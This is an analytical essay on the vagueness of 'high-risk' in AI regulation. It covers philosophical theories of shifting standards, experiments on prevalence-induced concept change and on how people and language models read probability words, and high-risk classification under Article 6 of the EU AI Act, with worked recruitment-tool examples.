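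Retracting a judgment is harder in regulation than in conversation. After the panel cleared model 54, the developer may have sold it to a hundred hospitals. The panel would have to recall the model or let it stay in use while banning a nearly identical one. Most regulators would probably choose the second option and call it a transitional arrangement, but they would be enforcing two standards at once.

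In *Vagueness in Context*, a review of Shapiro's book, Eklund (2006) questions whether the earlier and later verdicts are both true. The fact that people judge borderline cases differently on different occasions doesn't show that they are right each time. Shapiro answers that competent speakers' judgements determine the truth in borderline cases. Eklund agrees that judgements may help determine whether the word "bald" applies to a man called Harry, but finds it implausible that they determine whether Harry is bald. The objection is even more persuasive for risk, because even if a panel can decide which models its label covers, its decision doesn't change how many people a model hurts.

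Eklund is also unconvinced by Shapiro's account of higher-order vagueness, which relies on the vagueness of who counts as a competent speaker. The account adds categories, and each new boundary is as hard to believe in as the original one.

The comparison between a conversation's record and a scoreboard comes from a 1979 paper by David Lewis. He described how people adjust the score to make what someone has just said acceptable, which he called accommodation. If the chair of the panel announces that model 55 is high-risk and nobody objects, the others adopt a standard low enough for model 55 to meet. The prospect of an objection keeps the standard from moving in this way. When a panel reviews the models in order, the standard will therefore depend heavily on who speaks first and whether anyone is willing to argue.

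Åkerman notes, however, that Lewis thought this process changes only what counts as acceptable, or true enough for the moment, and not which things a vague word applies to. Lewis's panel and Shapiro's might issue the same verdicts in the same order, but they should describe them differently afterwards. Lewis's panel may have to concede that its clearance of model 54 was false, though reasonable at the time, while Shapiro's can maintain that the clearance was true.

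### The reviewer's state of mind

In *Vagueness without paradox*, Raffman (1994) attributes shifts in standards to the person judging. She describes fifty coloured patches that run from red to orange. Someone who judges two neighbouring patches as a pair sees both as red, but may classify them differently when judging each one alone.

Someone who judges the patches in the series one by one must switch from "red" to "orange" at some point. Raffman suggests that the person then also becomes disposed to call several of the previous patches orange, despite having just called them red. Similarly, a reviewer who flags model 55 would also flag model 52 if asked about it again. On this account, the standard depends on the reviewer's psychological state and is constrained only by the clear cases, not by a written record. Two reviewers working together can therefore have different standards without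 either noticing.

The panel's verdicts can also depend on which models it compares. Suppose it always compares a new release with the previous one. It will give both models the same label, so its judgment can change only between pairs. It might clear models 53 and 54 together, then flag 54 and 55 together. Model 54 would then have received opposite verdicts at consecutive meetings, even though neither the model nor the evidence had changed. Experiments would be needed to find out whether real judges behave this way.

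One complaint about Raffman's account is that it explains what people do during such a review but not what is wrong with the sorites argument, which isn't about anyone's behaviour. Raffman's 2014 theory no longer treats vagueness as a kind of context dependence. It allows many equally permissible stopping places in a single context. One reviewer may switch at model 52 and another at model 57 without either making a mistake, because each stopping place is arbitrary and binds nobody else. A threshold in a policy does bind reviewers, so a reviewer who ignores it is making a mistake.

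### Standards that depend on interests

Graff traces the movement to what people care about. She analyses "that car is expensive" as "that car costs significantly more than is typical". By the same analysis, a high-risk model poses significantly more risk than some norm, which could be written as:

"x is high-risk" is true when risk(x) !> norm,

where "!>" is her symbol for "is significantly greater than". Whether a difference is significant depends on people's interests as well as on its size. If someone making coffee spills a few grains, the amounts before and after are not equal, but they are the same for present purposes, because telling them apart would cost more effort than it was worth.

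Two models can also be the same for present purposes. When the panel compares the files on models 54 and 55 side by side, distinguishing them takes more effort than it is worth, so either both are significantly riskier than the norm or neither is. The boundary must then be between some other pair of models, and it moves again if the panel turns to that pair. According to Graff, the tolerance premise looks true because the boundary is never between the two models being compared.

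Her theory implies that a panel can draw a line by quickly sorting all the models into two groups, even if it could not have done so by carefully comparing similar models. She gives the example of a teacher who divides a class into two basketball leagues by height. The teacher can truthfully say afterwards that the tall children are in the A league, even though the shortest child in it is barely taller than the tallest child in the other.

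Graff places limits on how the standard can move. Clear cases have to stay clear, anything riskier than a high-risk model is also high-risk, and nothing can be both high-risk and low-risk. The norm is another limit, but there are different kinds of norm. A hundred bottles of beer are a lot to find in a refrigerator, even if they are too few for the party. A nephew who is short for his age may be "so tall" to an aunt who remembers him as much smaller. Likewise, a risk can be higher than is typical, higher than anyone expected or higher than people are willing to accept. A norm based on acceptable harm doesn't have to rise with a series of releases, but if the panel's norm is what it expected, and each release leads it to expect more risk from the next, its standard will rise.

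Graff calls it a delicate question whose interests count and mostly leaves it aside, but a regulator has to answer it. If a developer's interests count, her theory implies that the cost of an audit could make a model's extra risk insignificant, so that the model really would not be high-risk. Doubling the price of audits might then reduce the number of high-risk models without making any of them safer. That seems a good reason to say in a policy that significance depends on the interests of the people at risk.

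### Do the standards really move?

If standards move without anyone noticing, some ordinary reasoning that looks valid is unreliable. In Åkerman's example, someone looks at two borderline red books, says that the first is red and the second is red, and concludes that both are red. If what counts as red changed between the first two statements, there may be no single standard by which both books are red. A regulator who flags twelve models as high-risk in spring and nine in autumn, then reports a total of twenty-one, could be making the same mistake.

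Rosanna Keefe raised objections of this kind in 2007. Shapiro replied in *Vagueness and Context* that her arguments depend on too narrow a conception of context.

A short series creates another difficulty, because people can consider all of it at once. Eklund gives the example of the numbers "much smaller than 10". Similarly, if a panel has ten models on a single page, it can see every neighbouring pair, so the boundary cannot lie between two models that the panel is overlooking. Graff considers whether a vague word expresses nothing when too many similarities are obvious at once, but she prefers to say that people cannot attend to so many. Her explanation is plausible for a hundred models but much less so for ten.

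Åkerman also argues that contextualists claim more than they need. People may be inclined to treat neighbouring cases alike when they notice how similar the cases are, and that inclination would be enough to make the tolerance premise attractive, even if it didn't make their judgements true. This argument is convincing, and it means that someone can accept the psychological part of Raffman's or Graff's theory, and its predictions for a panel, while denying that the right standard moved.

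### Stanley's objection from ellipsis

Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, attacked contextualism with an argument from grammar. As Elbourne (2019) explains in *Vagueness, contextualism, and ellipsis*, the argument uses indexicals, which are words such as "me" and "here" whose reference depends on the context. "Hannah lives here and Bill does too" can only mean that they live in the same place. The second half leaves out "live here", and the missing "here" has to refer to the same place as the spoken one. Stanley took this to hold for indexicals in general.

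Suppose someone points at the models in turn and says, "If model 0 isn't high-risk, then model 1 isn't either, and if model 1 isn't, then model 2 isn't," and so on up to model 100. The speaker uses the word "high-risk" only once. If the word works like "here", its content must stay the same throughout, so the standard cannot move. But the argument is just as tempting, so Stanley concluded that a change in content cannot explain its appeal.

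Contextualists have several replies. Raffman denies that vague words are indexicals. She compares them with "big" in "That elephant is big, and so is that flea", where the standard changes although the speaker doesn't repeat the word. Joshua Gert's *Vague terms, indexicals, and vague indexicals* (2008) argues that there may be more than one sort of indexical, and that the vague sort need not follow the same rule as "here". Others hold that the content of "high-risk" stays the same while the set of things it applies to changes, so a rule about content doesn't affect their view. Graff's view is roughly of this kind, and Stanley criticised it separately.

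Elbourne challenges the rule itself. A racing commentator might say, "Jones is the current leader and… well, wait, now Smith is!" The missing words are "the current leader", and they refer to a different time from the spoken ones, so at least one indexical can change its content in ellipsis. This is a good counterexample, but it only partly defends contextualism, because the contextualist needs a change that people make repeatedly without being aware of it. The commentator saw the overtaking and drew attention to it with "now", and the difference between an elephant and a flea is also obvious to everyone.

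Another version of the argument, which Åkerman credits to Elia Zardini, is meant to keep the standard from shifting by mentioning it explicitly. Applied to the panel, it begins: "Model 0 isn't high-risk by the standard currently in force, and if model 0 isn't, then model 1 isn't either." This sounds just as compelling. Elbourne replies that "current" may also change its reference along the way, and that people can't hold unnoticed factors constant just by mentioning them. He may be right about conversation, but a policy could refer to the standard of a particular date, such as March 2024. That would prevent drift if reviewers could follow the instruction, but it wouldn't tell them what to do with a model that was already borderline then.

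### Whose context governs a written rule

The theories above were designed for conversation, but the people who write a rule are usually absent when someone applies it, and their standard may differ from the reader's. The UK government's phrase "today's most advanced models" raised the same problem.

Suppose that in 2024 the housing office's drafters and reviewers both counted a program as high-risk if it wrongly refused at least four households a year. The reviewers flagged a program that wrongly refused six. By 2026, the reviewers have become used to such errors and set the threshold at eight, so they clear the same program. The text of the rule hasn't changed, and which verdicts are true depends on whose standard counts.

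| Whose standard counts | "High-risk" (2024) | "Not high-risk" (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The drafters' | True | False |
| That of the reviewers who gave each verdict | True | True |
| That of whoever is now assessing the verdicts, in 2026 | False | True |

If the drafters' standard applies, the 2026 reviewers are wrong. If each set of reviewers uses its own standard, the two verdicts don't conflict, just as one person's "I am hungry" doesn't conflict with another's "I am not hungry". This second view is hard to accept, because the 2026 reviewers presumably think they disagree with their predecessors.

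Relativists preserve the disagreement by making truth depend on the assessor. *Assessment Sensitivity in Legal Discourse* (Kristan and Vignolo, 2017) applies a theory by the philosopher John MacFarlane, who distinguishes the context in which someone makes a statement from the one in which someone assesses it. In the paper's example, a boy named John says at ten that meat is not delicious, but at twenty he likes it. By his standards at twenty, his earlier statement is false, so he must retract it. He did nothing wrong by making it, though, because it was true by his standards at ten.

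A relativist would therefore require the 2026 reviewers to retract the 2024 verdict but not to blame the people who gave it. This goes further than Shapiro's retraction, which removes a verdict from the record but allows that it was true when given. Kristan and Vignolo argue that certain legal statements work in the relativist way. They assume that a final court's interpretation helps create the rule it applies, which they say many legal theorists accept at least for hard cases. Among other things, they want to explain retrospective overruling, in which a court's new reading of the law also governs past events.

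Judgments of risk are only partly like judgments of taste. Two reviewers may agree that a program wrongly refuses six households but disagree about whether six is high, and that disagreement could be faultless in the relativist's sense. But if one of them thinks the program wrongly refuses only two, at least one reviewer is mistaken, whatever the standard of assessment. Relativism also means that a later panel with a stricter standard will have to say that a program its predecessors cleared was high-risk all along. This is a problem for the developer, who may not have commissioned the audit that a high-risk program needed. A legislature could address this by tying penalties to the verdict in force at the time.

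The drafters' context seems the safest choice, but drafters often had no exact standard in mind. Soames suggests looking for their purpose. He imagines a father who, after boys from out of town have attacked several girls, tells his daughter Susan never to accept a ride from a stranger. An old lady whom Susan has often nodded to offers her a ride. It is unclear whether the lady counts as a stranger, but the father clearly wasn't worried about people like her, so Susan accepts. If a town council made the father's instruction into law, police who consistently excused cases like Susan's would make the law more precise than its text.

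The rule's purpose can also determine whether the housing office's standard was allowed to move. If the drafters wanted to protect families from losing a home through a software error, six wrongly refused households matter as much in 2026 as in 2024, even though reviewers have become used to such refusals. If the drafters wanted to send a few auditors to the worst programs, a standard that rises with the market does what they intended. But Soames acknowledges that lawmakers may have had no single purpose or left too little evidence of one, in which case the people applying the rule have to do more of the lawmaking themselves.

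### Legitimate shifts and loss of content

Suppose that, with no change to the policy, the panel keeps clearing releases until it clears model 100, which everyone once regarded as clearly high-risk. An epistemicist would say the panel is wrong unless people in general have changed how they use "high-risk". If they have, the boundary may have moved beyond model 100, and the word has a new content that the drafters never chose. A supervaluationist would allow the panel to move the cut-off from model 45 to model 55, since both are acceptable completions of the word's meaning, but no acceptable completion clears model 100. The word loses content if the range of acceptable completions grows until every model in the series is borderline. Degree theorists can similarly let the panel choose a verdict that is about half true, but not one that is completely false.

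For Kamp, Soames and Shapiro, a legitimate shift leaves the panel with a consistent set of verdicts. The panel may declare model 55 high-risk if it also withdraws the clearance of model 54, but it may not clear model 100 while still accepting that model 100 is a clear case of high risk. But suppose that new members of the panel have learned the word from recent releases, and nobody uses model 100 as an example of high risk any more. Clearing model 100 is then no longer inconsistent, so these theories give no reason to object. They rely on clear cases to restrain the standard but don't explain why those cases stay clear. Lewis's theory is stricter. The word still applies to the same models as before, so the verdict that model 100 is not high-risk is false, however readily the panel accepts it.

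Under Raffman's later theory, reviewers may stop applying the term at different places in the borderline region, but someone who never stops is no longer using it competently. Graff holds that the standard may move when the relevant interests change. If the only change is that reviewers have grown tired of writing audit orders, the shift is legitimate only if their convenience counts as a relevant interest.

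Relativists are the most permissive. They accept the panel's use of "high-risk" if the panel sincerely adopts a standard above 7.2 times the risk of model 0 and retracts every earlier verdict that conflicts with it. Someone who objects to the release of model 100 then has to argue that the model does too much harm, whatever the panel calls it.

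## Experiments on how people shift their standards and read risk words

Philosophers disagree about whether a panel may let its standard shift. Whether panels do so is an empirical question, and psychologists have mostly studied simpler judgements, such as whether a dot is blue. Dots are useful because an experimenter can show someone the same dot early and late in an experiment and see whether the answer changes. The housing office's check, in which current reviewers judge an old file, works the same way.

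### Dots, faces and research proposals

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) ran seven experiments on what happens when the share of clear cases changes. In the first, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, for half a second each and pressed a key to classify each as blue or not blue. In one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. In the other, that share began to fall after the 200th dot and reached 6% by the 351st.

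The first group judged dots the same way at the end as at the start. The second group began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, mostly dots from the middle of the range. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. It is a small example of drift, because the label on the key stayed the same while the students applied it to more dots.

| Study | Items | Participants | Design | Result |
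|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dots | 21 | Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | "Blue" expanded |
| 2 | Dots | 39 | Same, with a warning about the fall | "Blue" expanded |
| 3 | Dots | 91 | Same, with instructions or a bonus for some | "Blue" expanded |
| 4 | Dots | 37 | Sudden fall for some, gradual for others | "Blue" expanded |
| 5 | Dots | 22 | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | "Blue" shrank |
| 6 | Faces | 48 | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | "Threat" expanded |
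| 7 | Research proposals | 84 | Unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | "Unethical" expanded |

The seventh study is the closest to regulatory review. Students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals that other people had already rated for acceptability. One ambiguous proposal was to give volunteers a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, students grew more likely to reject ambiguous ones. But the proposals averaged only 25 words, and the students didn't have to justify their decisions.

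### Warnings, payment and rising prevalence

In the second study, warning participants that blue dots would become less common did not remove the effect. In the third, the experimenters told some students to judge a dot the same way if they saw it again. They gave others the same instruction and offered $10 to each of the five most consistent participants.

Levari and colleagues measured the shift with a regression coefficient that compares each group's changes over time with those of the stable group. The coefficient was 22.0 with neither the instruction nor the bonus, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with both. The instruction alone therefore did not help and may have increased the shift, while the two together reduced it by about 30%. A larger bonus might have reduced it further. Medical Xpress (2018) quoted Gilbert, one of the researchers, as saying that awareness of the problem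 was not enough to prevent it and that nobody yet knew what would be enough.

The fifth study is the most relevant to a panel whose systems are getting more dangerous. When blue dots became common, students stopped calling some borderline dots blue. If the same happens with risk, a panel that sees a growing number of dangerous models would become more lenient towards borderline ones. A panel that sees fewer dangerous models, perhaps because safeguards have worked, would become stricter and may not notice the improvement. There is less evidence for the shift towards leniency, which comes from one small study of colours.

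Levari and colleagues consider some of these shifts reasonable. A shopper who finds no yellow bananas can count speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer shouldn't start counting jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. Whether the standard for "high-risk" should shift like the one for "ripe" or stay fixed like the one for "assault" depends on the purpose of the rule, as it did for the housing office.

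### How well the effect replicates

The colour result has held up in several other experiments. Mühlbauer reports two successful replications in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found the same result among online participants who received no feedback on their answers, in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. However, according to a March 2026 comment on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page, a student could not replicate the first study online.

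The evidence is weaker for more complex concepts. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) asked 138 students whether statements such as "A person has few social contacts and tends to withdraw" described part of a mental illness. As clear descriptions of illness became rare, students counted more of the other statements as part of a mental illness. The effect was small (p = 0.02), and the researchers estimated that the study had only 65% power to detect it. They excluded students of medicine and psychology, so the result shows little about clinicians.

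Clearer Thinking tried to replicate a 2022 study in which young women who saw more and more thin bodies became more likely to judge ambiguous ones overweight. The replication had 201 participants, compared with 419 in the original, and found a much smaller effect in the same direction that was not statistically significant. Clearer Thinking doesn't treat this as strong evidence against the original, because both experiments showed few bodies in the range where judgements were most likely to change, so the smaller replication may have lacked the statistical power to detect the effect.

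### Why the judgements move

One explanation is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965. As Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe it, people combine two pieces of information about an item. One is its position between the lowest and highest items they have seen, and the other is its rank among them. A simple version is:

judgement = w × (position in the range) + (1 − w) × (share of items below it)

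Suppose a panel gives the two parts equal weight (w = 0.5) and calls a model high-risk if the result is at least 0.6. The table shows how the panel would judge a model with a risk of 50 in four series, each with a minimum risk of zero.

| Other models in the series | Position in range | Share below | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly up to 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% below 50, maximum 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
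| 90% above 50, maximum 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 90% below 50, maximum 500 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The model becomes high-risk only in the second series, where dangerous models are rare. Dangerous models are just as rare in the fourth series, but one is so much worse than the rest that the model no longer stands out. Levari tested this prediction in a 2022 paper. According to Albrecht and Spektor, extending the range of the rare category reduced or eliminated the effect. If panels behave the same way, seeing one catastrophic system could make them more tolerant of moderately dangerous ones.

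Another possibility is that each judgement depends on the items and answers just before it, even when the overall mix is stable. A panel's verdict on a file could then depend on where the file came in the pile. Mühlbauer found that both range-frequency theory and a model in which people keep adjusting a cut-off could predict the size and timing of the colour effect, so the colour data may not be enough to tell which mechanism is at work.

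Albrecht and Spektor doubt that any purely statistical mechanism fully explains the effect, because studies have found it in judgements of women's bodies but not men's. Stereotypes might explain the difference. But Clearer Thinking failed to replicate the result for women, so the difference is weak evidence against range-frequency theory.

### Feedback and expert judges

Research on airport screening and radiology seems to contradict the dot studies. Screeners who rarely see a weapon become less willing to report one, so they miss more of them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications on visual search and found a large average shift of this kind, 1.8 standard deviations. That figure may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and the researchers could obtain data for fewer than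 half of the eligible results.

Lyu and colleagues showed that feedback can explain the contradiction. They cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% and analysed data from 51 people who judged dots both with and without feedback on whether each answer was correct. When blue dots became rare, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue if they got no feedback, but fewer dots blue if they did. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had the feedback first did not expand the category afterwards.

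The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how often they answer "no" and compensate by answering "yes" more often. People with feedback can see that most of their mistakes at low prevalence are false alarms, so they answer "yes" less often.

An AI review panel may find out if a system it cleared later hurts people, but nobody may ever learn that a system it blocked was harmless. A panel that hears mostly about the harmful systems it cleared might become stricter. These experiments can't confirm that, because they gave participants feedback on both kinds of error.

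Experts' standards can shift too. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 21 medical professionals and 25 novices to identify abnormal blood cells. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal if they received feedback, but neither changed its standard significantly without it. The professionals shifted less than the novices, but even those who reviewed more than 1,000 blood smears a year shifted.

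In *Hip fracture or not?*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023) compared doctors who regularly diagnose hip fractures with other doctors and medical students. Nobody received feedback during the task. When fractures were rare, the specialists leaned towards "no fracture" and the others towards "fracture". The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.04), and neither group's own shift was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

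In both medical studies, experts were better than novices at telling the two kinds of image apart, whatever the prevalence. This ability is separate from the standard people apply. A panel could rank twenty AI systems correctly both times it was asked, but draw the line for "high-risk" after the tenth system in 2024 and after the fifteenth in 2026.

It is hard to say how much else applies to AI review. A panel may consider ten systems a year, whereas the students in the first study judged 1,000 dots in a single session. Panel members can also reread old decisions and argue with each other, which might keep the standard steady or might let one confident member shift it for everyone. The participants in these experiments worked alone, so the results don't show which is more likely.

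### Up the series and back down

Shapiro's theory predicts that a panel working upward through a series of models, then back down, will keep saying "high-risk" for a while on the way down. Psychologists call this hysteresis. Paul Égré, Vincent de Gardelle and David Ripley tested for it in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* (2013), using squares that changed gradually between green and blue or between yellow and orange, in both directions.

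They found the opposite. People gave up the first colour name sooner than hysteresis would predict. If a risk panel did the same, it might start saying "high-risk" at model 48 on the way up and stop at model 52 on the way down. Models 48 to 52 would then count as high-risk only on the upward pass, whereas hysteresis would make them more likely to count as high-risk on the downward pass.

The effect did not appear when people matched colours instead of naming them, which suggests that it comes from how people apply the words, not from a change in how they see the squares. It may resemble the contrast in the dot studies, since someone who has seen only green squares will find the first bluish one striking.

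The result supports the contextualist view that verdicts on borderline cases depend on what came before, even when the full range of items stays the same. But it counts against the more specific claim that a verdict tends to carry over to the next similar case, at least for colours. It also does not refute Åkerman's point that verdicts can shift without the correct standard moving.

### The other words on the form

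A reviewer's use of a word may also depend on which other words are available. In criminal law, "knowingly" describes a more serious state of mind than "recklessly", which is more serious than "negligently". Mott and Solomon (2026) found that mock jurors were less likely to say that someone had acted "knowingly" when their instructions also mentioned "recklessly", and less likely to say "recklessly" when "negligently" was available. Giving jurors legal definitions of "knowingly" and "recklessly" did not remove the first pattern.

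Risk levels usually come in sets too. If a regulator adds "moderate-risk" to a form that previously offered only "high-risk" and "low-risk", reviewers may move some systems out of the high category even though its definition hasn't changed. Someone comparing the old and new totals could mistake the drop in high-risk systems for an improvement in the systems themselves. The jurors in the study, however, were judging blame rather than technology.

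### What readers take "likely" to mean

Even if a panel uses its words consistently, the people who read its verdicts may understand them differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 intelligence estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds that meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed the odds were much lower.

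Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds of an attack they had in mind. Their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance, so they had approved the same sentence while disagreeing about whether an attack was more likely than not. These were experienced analysts, which suggests that other expert panels may also agree on a word while disagreeing about the risk.

Kent proposed attaching numbers to the words. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take 6. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change later adopted a similar scale. In its 2007 assessment, "likely" meant above 66%, "very likely" above 90%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

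David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public reads the probability terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Their largest study, *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), used 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. People read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so their estimates were too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Printing the numerical range beside the term in each sentence brought their estimates closer to the official meanings, helped them tell the terms apart and made interpretations more alike across languages.

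That is good evidence for putting the number next to the word instead of in an annex. But Budescu's participants were interpreting other people's verdicts. A reviewer deciding whether a harm is "likely" must estimate its probability, and that estimate could drift even if everyone knows that "likely" means above 66%. The scale also doesn't cover severity.

### Language models as readers

Developers and evaluators also use language models to grade text, so it matters how the models read risk words. Catarina Belém and colleagues tested ten models in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024). They gave each model statements in which a person expressed uncertainty with words such as "probably", and asked what probability that person had in mind. Seven of the ten gave probabilities similar to people's.

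However, the models' answers depended more than people's did on whether the statement was true. "Probably" expresses the same confidence whether the claim is true or false, but the models' own knowledge tended to affect how they read the word. A grader with this fault might read "serious harm is unlikely" differently depending on whether it had already judged the system dangerous. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may do better.

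Albrecht and Spektor tested whether a small neural network that processes sequences of numbers would show prevalence-induced concept change, and found the reverse. After training on labelled examples in which one category became rare, the network correctly identified only 61% of the rare items in an unbalanced test, but almost all of the common ones. Many systems trained to minimise errors have this bias, since guessing the common category is usually right. The network was far too simple to show what a language model would do with an evaluation report.

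An experiment on language models could repeat the ethics-board study with AI risk files. In one condition, the model would read all the files in a single conversation, with high-risk ones becoming rarer. In another, it would read each file in a new conversation, so it couldn't compare the file with previous ones. A shift that appeared only in the single conversation would have to come from the earlier material.

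## "High-risk" defined by a list: the EU AI Act

The people in these experiments judged matters of degree, such as how blue a dot was or how unethical a proposal seemed, and their standards often shifted. A legislature can try to avoid such shifts by not asking for judgements of degree. The EU AI Act defines "high-risk" mostly by listing products and uses, so an official classifies a system by looking up what it is for instead of estimating how much harm it does.

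Under the Act, the housing office would probably have reached the same conclusion in both reviews. The list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for essential public assistance, and ranking applicants for emergency housing seems to be such a use. The classification would not change if the second vendor's program made fewer mistakes. It also would not change if a caseworker checked each ranking, because human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

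### The product route

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the wording in force since July 2026.

Under the product route in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, one of the EU product laws in Annex I must cover the system, or cover a product in which the system is a safety component. Second, the same law must require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them.

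Suppose a hospital's infusion pump needs an outside assessment under the medical devices law listed in Annex I. An AI program that stops the pump when it detects air in the line is a safety component, so it is high-risk. An AI program that dims the screen to save power is not high-risk, because Article 6(1a) excludes systems that only improve performance or convenience. But if a fault in the dimming program could switch off the pump, Article 6(1b) makes the program a safety component.

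This route depends on other laws. If the EU stopped requiring outside assessments for infusion pumps, the program that detects air would no longer be high-risk, even though the AI Act itself had not changed.

### The use route

Article 6(2) adds every system intended for a use in Annex III. The annex has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It covers only particular uses within each area. Under essential services, for example, it includes systems that price life and health insurance but not car insurance. It also includes credit scoring, with an exception for detecting financial fraud.

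The European Commission treats the list of uses as exhaustive. A provider, usually the company that develops and sells a system, must classify the system before putting it on the market. It can do so without any record of harm because the classification depends on the system's intended use.

### The exception and the rule on profiling

The phrase "significant risk", which the European Parliament's draft had tried to define, returns in Article 6(3). A system with a use in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The article then gives four conditions, any one of which is enough for the exception to apply:

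- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, such as a drafted text.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, and isn't meant to replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing the files.

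According to the Commission's draft, nobody has to assess separately whether the risk is significant. A system that meets one condition can be exempt even if some risk remains. On this reading, the four conditions determine whether a system can be exempt, and the vague phrase about significant risk only explains their purpose.

But the Commission also wants officials to interpret the conditions narrowly, and in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence the decision. Officials therefore still have to decide what is "material", what is "narrow" and what counts as "proper" review. The draft explains that proper review is "meaningful and comprehensive", but those words are also vague.

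Its examples are more helpful. Sorting school applications by the grade each child is applying for is a narrow procedural task, but labelling documents by usefulness is not, because it involves a value judgement. A program that flags contradictions in a finished report counts as improving it, but one that proposes a substantially different conclusion does not.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it may not involve any prediction or judgement. The rule covers only systems whose use is listed in Annex III, so it doesn't make a music app high-risk for profiling its listeners to choose songs.

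Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exception. Those that claim it must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the documents, overrule the provider and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Koessler and colleagues' worry about hindsight applies here too, because a provider that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to judge its own product's task to be narrow.

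### Two recruitment tools

Suppose a company sells two programs to employers. A ranker scores each applicant's suitability for a job and gives recruiters a list of the best fifty. A reformatter converts every CV to the same layout without changing its content.

| Step | Ranker | Reformatter |
|---|---|---|
| Does it meet the conditions of the product route? | No | No |
| Is its use in Annex III? | Yes, recruitment | Probably, recruitment |
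| Does it meet a condition for the exception? | No, it evaluates applicants | Yes, its task is preparatory |
| Does it profile people? | Yes | No |
| Result | High-risk | Not high-risk, but the provider must document and register it |

The ranker is high-risk even if recruiters can ignore its scores. The European Commission gives a similar example, in which recruiters can override the rankings but use them as a primary input. Because the ranker uses personal data to evaluate people's likely suitability, the rule on profiling would keep it in the category even if its task were narrow.

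The reformatter's result is less settled than the table suggests. The draft gives converting file formats as an example of a preparatory task, which implies that the tool has a use listed in Annex III and needs the exception. But the next paragraph suggests that tools that only present facts, such as an unaltered employment history, may fall outside the annex, in which case the provider would have nothing to register. The draft also calls organising CVs in a searchable database a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks, presumably by mistake.

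The company might also improve the reformatter one feature at a time. The next version sorts degrees into standard categories, which the draft allows. A later version shows each applicant's years of experience at the top of the page, and the one after that puts the most experienced applicants first. By the time the program estimates how much of that experience is relevant, it is a ranker.

This is a sorites series of features instead of risk scores. The Commission acknowledges that analysing and filtering applications "form part of a continuum", and treats analysis as filtering once it influences who reaches the later stages. By that test, a program that lists the most experienced applicants first is probably filtering, even though it doesn't assess anyone. If a recruiter with a thousand applications reads only the first fifty, the applicants further down have no chance of reaching the next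 stage.

Splitting the ranker into harmless-looking modules wouldn't help the company because, under the draft, connected modules are assessed together if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. A reformatter that feeds the ranker can therefore lose its exemption unless it is genuinely separable.

### What a general-purpose system is for

Both routes rely on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising, statements and technical documentation. The classification therefore depends partly on documents the provider writes. Two identical programs could be classified differently if one vendor advertises its program for hiring and the other for sorting recipes.

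Chatbots and other systems with no single purpose are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider that presents a system as broadly useful, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is taken to intend those uses too, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The system is then high-risk. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

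Suppose a chatbot's terms forbid using it for recruitment, but a video on the company's website shows a manager asking it to pick the best of forty CVs. The chatbot would be high-risk. If the company removed the video and clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials, the chatbot could stop being high-risk. A customer that then adapted it to rank applicants could take on a provider's obligations, because the customer would have changed the chatbot's intended purpose.

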